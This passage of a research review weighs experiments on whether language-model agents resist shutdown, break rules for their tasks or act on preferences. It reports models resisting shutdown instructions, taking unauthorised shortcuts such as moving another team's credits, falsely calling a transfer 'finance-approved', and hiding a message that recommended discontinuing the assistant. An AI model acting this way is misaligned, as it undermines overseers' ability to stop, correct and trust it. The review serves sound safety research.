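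When Gemini failed to comply after the advance instruction, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of these cases, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Rajamanoharan compares this to an escape room in which a voice warns that taking the key will end the game. Most players would assume the warning was another puzzle. The clarified wording also stopped o3 and o4-mini from resisting in 500 runs each.

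Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance and that the set-up provides little evidence of a drive to survive. They say the models may still have a mild preference for survival that this experiment is too noisy to detect. Two details of the design weaken the evidence further. The clarified instruction stated which order came first, but it also told the model to keep running the command, because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether in an apparent attempt to comply. The threat to wipe the model appeared only alongside this clarified instruction, which had already brought compliance to 100%. If a clear order outweighs a wish to survive, the threat would have no visible effect there. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have been more informative, because the rate had room to fall.

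### Palisade's follow-up

Palisade's researchers also tested clearer instructions. According to Thorstad, telling the models to allow a shutdown cut resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the instruction added that this applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

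Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a different figure: the stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. The position of the instruction may explain the difference. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a version of the test in which the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions that take priority over the user's. Most models then resisted more. Neither a wish to survive nor a simple misunderstanding would lead us to expect this increase.

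The Palisade researchers replied to critics that survival and ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation". They think reinforcement learning most likely taught some models to put completing tasks above following instructions, though they say this needs further work. Both groups attribute most of the resistance to the task, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. They differ on how much of the resistance comes from a misunderstanding.

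A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post made the more basic objection that a model that avoids shutdown to finish some maths has worked out that it can't finish if it is off. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, so it could lead to self-preservation wherever a model has a task and no explicit order to the contrary. On this view, the model's compliance with the clarified instruction shows that it gave the instruction more weight, not that it didn't reason this way. Nanda replied that a goal taken from the prompt is much less worrying than one a model carries from context to context, because developers can add constraints to the prompt. The experiment can't settle that disagreement, because both sides expect the model to comply when the order is clear.

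### Updating on the results

The table below works through the evidence on Gemini with invented probabilities. "Self-preservation" here means valuing survival for its own sake. Each row treats a whole experiment as one observation because its runs all share one scenario and one wording. Multiplying the probabilities of 1,000 runs as if they were independent would produce enormous odds.

| | Self-preservation | Task completion | Misread instructions |
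|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the experiments | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance that it resists in the original set-up | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that it complies once the task is finished | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that it complies once the priority is clear | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability after all three results | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

The original resistance does not change the probabilities, although it is the result that attracted attention. Waiting until the task is finished best separates survival from task completion, because a model that values survival still has a reason to resist then. If the observer thinks a self-preserving model would usually obey a clear order, she might replace the 0.2 in the fourth row with 0.8. The final probability of self-preservation would then be 0.11.

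Grok 4 needs a separate calculation, because a single verdict on "AI shutdown resistance" averaged across the two models would describe neither. Suppose the chance that a model goes on resisting after the clarification is 0.5 if it wants to survive or to finish the task, and 0.1 if it misread its instructions. If the three explanations again start out equally likely, Grok 4's 67% resistance rate lowers the probability of misreading to 0.09 and leaves the other two at 0.45 each. The finished-task version of the test would help distinguish between them.

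### Shutdown requests in ordinary work

A sudden shutdown message during a maths problem is odd, and the models sometimes noticed this. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) instead insert shutdown requests into ordinary work. They take a recorded session of an agent doing a task, cut it off at a chosen point, add a request to stop, and see how a model continues. The model can check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its authorised operator.

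The study tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), Terminal-Bench 2 (work on a command line) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with a coding assistant). With six kinds of request and ten points of interruption, this came to 63,000 trials. The models failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2, in 3.6% of trials. The rate was 1.4% for the SWE-chat tasks and 0.8% for the software repairs. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, while four models stayed at or below 1.1% on all three sources.

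Doubt about who sent the request strongly affected the results. In an earlier version without signatures, the rate on Terminal-Bench was 47.5% for Qwen and 23.0%, instead of zero, for Anthropic's Fable 5. Ignoring an unsigned order can be sensible, because an attacker may have written it. When the researchers hid a request to stop inside files the agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 such requests, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. An observer who knew only the 23% figure might have inferred that Fable 5 resists shutdown, but much of it may reflect caution about forged orders.

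Some of the remaining refusals fit a goal of completing the task. Telling an agent that the requesting team had cancelled the task produced the lowest non-compliance on all three sources. On SWE-chat the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. Cancellation removes the reason to keep running if a model's goal is to finish the task, but not if its goal is to survive. However, the requests differed in several ways. For example, the cancellation notice never mentioned termination, so it may have seemed less like a shutdown.

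Other refusals look like misreadings. After being warned that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. On another occasion, it confirmed that a request was genuine but still asked for a delay because the finished work was "unsubmitted". However, the models gave no reason for 52% of the refusals on SWE-bench, and Biyani and colleagues warn that a stated reason doesn't establish the model's real motive.

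The method tests whether an agent stops when asked, but not whether it would act beforehand to prevent such a request. It also covers only goals that come from the context, such as repairing a program. A low rate of noncompliance therefore suggests that people can interrupt the agent's ordinary work, but it is little evidence of how a model would behave if it had acquired a lasting goal in training and expected a shutdown to frustrate it.

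### When breaking a rule is useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) combines the four kinds of change in one set of experiments. It gives agents seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short. The agent can scale the service down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent has to find it among the tools.

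Ten models attempted every task three times under eight conditions, which gives 1,680 runs, or 210 per condition. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The table gives the count for each condition, calculated from the overall total and the reported differences.

| Condition | Shortcut taken (of 210 runs) |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, but the agent is under observation | 6 |
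| Baseline, but the rule is vague | 14 |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential stakes | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two conditions that permit the shortcut. Agents took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. An agent that habitually used whatever tool was at hand, or that wanted credits for their own sake, would take the shortcut whether or not it helped. The result fits an agent pursuing the task it was given, which is a goal, though not a hidden one.

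Blocking the official route had the largest effect. In most trials where an agent took a shortcut, it had tried the official route first, as you would expect from an agent pursuing a goal. But even with the route blocked, agents didn't take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. When GPT-5.5 couldn't cover the budget shortfall, it reported the problem and stopped. GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits and wrote that the finance department would sort it out afterwards. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that this condition measures ability as well as willingness, since the agent has to be able to get round the block.

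Misunderstanding explains some of the shortcuts but probably not most. Vague rules raised the count from 4 to 14, so clarity matters. Yet in 69 of the 83 cases the researchers confirmed by reading the record, the agent had opened a document stating the limits before it crossed them. In a follow-up with two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report being stuck cut this to 4 of 18. A way to report being stuck should have helped little if the agents had simply misread the rule, so its effect suggests that they also needed a permitted option when the task became impossible.

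Those two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. The figures for each condition therefore reflect a few models more than language models in general. The experiments also record only actions. Some agents gave false accounts of their actions, such as calling an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved", but the researchers found no direct evidence of a coherent strategy against the user.

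Järviniemi and colleagues varied twelve features of the situation across eleven scenarios and 23 models. In one scenario, an assistant sorting a chief executive's messages could hide one that recommended discontinuing the assistant. Six features, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and people's, were *strategic*, meaning that they should matter to an agent working out how to get what it wants. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, should matter less. The researchers measured each effect as a proportional change in the odds of misbehaviour, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts about the same as one from 33% to 50%.

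Strategic and non-strategic features predicted behaviour about equally well. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, setting that goal against people's wishes, telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. A threat to the AI was not among them. The models were therefore partly strategic, but their behaviour also depended heavily on non-strategic features. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the division between the two groups as a judgement call, which affects this conclusion. They count an instruction not to misbehave as non-strategic, although an agent with the goal of obeying its developers would have good reason to respond to it.

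### Preferences that do not work as incentives

These experiments varied whether an action served an assigned task. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether the preferences researchers infer from pairwise choices can motivate a model as an assigned task does. Seven models first chose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or religions, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The utilities fitted to these choices predicted further choices with an average accuracy of 94%, so the models ranked the outcomes consistently.

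The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They were told that if an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each model did the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged which piece was better without seeing which outcome the sponsor would fund. If the ranking reflected what the model wanted, and effort improved its chance of winning, it should have written better when the sponsor would fund the outcome it ranked higher.

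Offering models a preferred outcome did not reliably improve their writing. Pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Offering a preferred outcome also worked no better than offering nothing.

The researchers ruled out two possible explanations for a failure like this: that the models were already doing their best, and that the judges couldn't see the difference. When they added a plea about how important the competition was, the pieces won 76.8% of comparisons, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave 61.2%. The promised outcome could matter too, since pieces written to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons against pieces with no sponsor.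 But a trained reluctance to assist with anything harmful could explain that result even if the models don't weigh outcomes.

This is good evidence against treating a fitted utility as a goal in the full sense. The utility summarises how a model answers a certain kind of question, and in this test it didn't predict how well the model worked. It is weaker evidence that the preferences never affect behaviour. The paper cites a study in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and their refusals, both of which resemble choices more than effort. A model may also have doubted that any sponsor existed. And a person who would rather save one group than another might work equally hard for either, so a top-third outcome and a bottom-third outcome may not differ enough as prizes. The comparison with no prize partly answers the last objection.

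To call a preference a goal, an observer needs to specify what it should affect besides answers to the same kind of question. If it predicts only those answers, it is safer to call it a ranking.

### Looking inside the model as well

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed the situation and watched what the model did. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined such tests with measurements of a model's internal activations. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through a grid one step at a time towards a marked square. It could see the whole grid as text, so a wrong turn couldn't be due to a hidden wall.

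The researchers first reflected each grid, rotated it, swapped its rows and columns, and exchanged the start and the goal. These changes should make no difference to an agent looking for the marked square. A habit such as preferring to move right would have shown up as a change in performance, but they found no significant difference on any measure. Performance did fall as the grids became larger and more crowded with walls.

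Next, the researchers added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it collected the key in 67% of runs. A planner aiming only to reach the goal would have no reason to favour that route. Keys usually matter in games and puzzles, so the agent may have learned to treat them as worth having. The behaviour therefore fits a goal combined with a habit triggered by a particular cue. The observer needed the useless key to see the habit, because the goal and the habit led to the same moves while the door was there.

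The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. They also recovered some of the agent's next few moves. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this internal map. The activations held more information about the layout and later steps before the model reasoned in words, and more about the next move afterwards.

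The map helps an observer interpret mistakes. Suppose the goal is two squares to the left of the agent, but the decoded map puts it two squares to the right, and the agent moves right. An observer who saw only the behaviour would see the agent move away from its goal, but the map shows that it moved towards where it believed the goal was, so the error lies in its belief. If the map were correct and the agent still moved right, a habit or a competing goal would be a better explanation.

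Probes have limits that greater accuracy would not remove. The grid is in the model's input, so its activations must contain information about the layout in some form. The map needed a non-linear probe, which can do some computing of its own, so an observer might credit the model with a map that the probe had partly computed. As with the persona probes, showing that the network uses the information would require steering. And a model would need to represent the marked square's position equally well whether it was trying to reach the square or avoid it.

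Arghal and colleagues also knew which goal to look for, because their prompt told the agent which square to reach. To train a probe for a goal that nobody assigned, an observer needs examples labelled with that goal, so she has to guess the goal first.
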